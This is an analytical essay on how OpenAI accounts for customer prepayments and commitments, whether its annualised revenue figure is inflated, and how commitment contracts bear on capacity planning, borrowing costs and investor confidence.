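OpenAI doesn't record revenue when a customer signs a commitment or pays in advance. Suppose a customer commits to $36 million over three years and prepays the first $12 million. OpenAI's cash rises by $12 million, but it records the prepayment as a liability because it owes the customer that much service. If the customer uses $1 million worth in January, OpenAI records $1 million of revenue and the liability falls to $11 million. If the customer loses the right to use the last $2 million, OpenAI eventually records that as revenue too.

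The customer has promised the other $24 million but doesn't owe it yet. Listed companies report such promises separately as remaining performance obligations, which cover work they have contracted to do but haven't yet delivered. Oracle had $664 billion of these at the end of August, almost ten times its annual revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Annualised revenue has no standard definition, so a company could treat prepayments differently when calculating it. Ed Zitron, a writer who is highly critical of the AI industry, alleged that customers' prepayments would inflate OpenAI's figure. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their cloud bills, responded by citing practice in the cloud business.

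Zitron's worry would be serious if OpenAI counted cash as it arrived. Multiplying the $12 million prepayment by twelve would give $144 million, even though the customer spends only $12 million a year. If OpenAI instead multiplied the customer's January usage by twelve, it would get the correct $12 million.

Cloud practice partly supports Quinn. Cloud providers already sell such commitments, some of them paid upfront, so OpenAI doesn't need a suspicious motive to do the same. That shows the contracts are normal, but a company selling normal contracts can still report a misleading number.

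The best evidence on how OpenAI calculates the figure is Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, which reports that OpenAI adds the money from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of customers' use, based on recent data. A prepayment for API use wouldn't raise the figure until the customer used it. OpenAI might count an annual commitment as a subscription, in which case a customer who had committed to $12 million but was using only $8 million worth would add $12 million. That would overstate use, but the customer would still owe the money. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

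Annualised revenue of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion a month. If OpenAI earned that in September, its quarterly results imply that it earned only $5.8 billion in July and August together, so September was about 43% above the average of those two months. A jump that large is possible, since OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and it released new models in September. OpenAI may also have projected the $50 billion figure from its best few weeks.

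However, the figure stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, when it should have dropped again if a burst of prepayments had inflated it in September. The full-year forecast of $35 billion that Dina reports also fits a fourth quarter at that rate. Zitron's charge therefore looks wrong so far, though OpenAI could settle this by publishing its method. Partner sales have caused more confusion, since they help explain the $20 billion difference between the two figures reported in the autumn. They may also affect Guaranteed Capacity. If a customer spends part of its commitment through a cloud provider, OpenAI may record less revenue than the customer pays.

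### Planning and borrowing

The strongest argument for commitments is that they help OpenAI decide how much to build. Without a commitment, customers' forecasts are unreliable, because customers lose nothing by being optimistic. A customer that has to pay for capacity it doesn't use will forecast more carefully. Those forecasts are valuable even if commitments cover only a small part of OpenAI's bills, because a few large customers can reveal a lot about future demand.

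OpenAI might also be able to borrow at a lower rate against take-or-pay contracts with large, creditworthy companies. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its debt expensive, according to Dina. But lenders also consider the credit of the customer who ultimately pays. Cape Fear Advisors found that IREN pays about 7.1% on the money it borrowed for its Microsoft contract and 9% on money for customers with weaker credit.

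But cheaper borrowing can't make up for a 15% discount. If a customer would have bought the same amount at list price anyway, OpenAI gives up about 18 cents a year for each dollar committed. To recover that through an interest saving of 1.9 percentage points, it would have to borrow more than nine times the annual commitment. The customer's payments over three years total only three times the annual commitment, and no sensible lender would lend more than that. At a 5% discount, OpenAI would have to borrow 2.8 times the annual commitment, which is just about conceivable.

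OpenAI needed support beyond customer commitments for its longest contract, the lease on the Ohio campus. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant and has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover the loss in value, up to $105 billion. That limit is more than five times the hypothetical $18.75 billion in customer commitments, and Nvidia's backing protects SB Energy long after a three-year customer contract would have ended.

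Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business all rely on contracts with OpenAI for much of their future revenue, according to 鲍's *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (2026). If OpenAI couldn't pay, these suppliers might prefer to delay or shrink its contracts rather than lose their largest customer, especially if the buildings had no other tenants.

Commitments could matter more to OpenAI's investors. The company plans to go public in 2027 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Its revenue has been flat for two months, and investors can't tell whether customers will spend more next year or leave for Anthropic. Even $18.75 billion in signed contracts would be small next to Google Cloud's $462 billion backlog, but it would show that some large customers expect to be using OpenAI's models in 2029.
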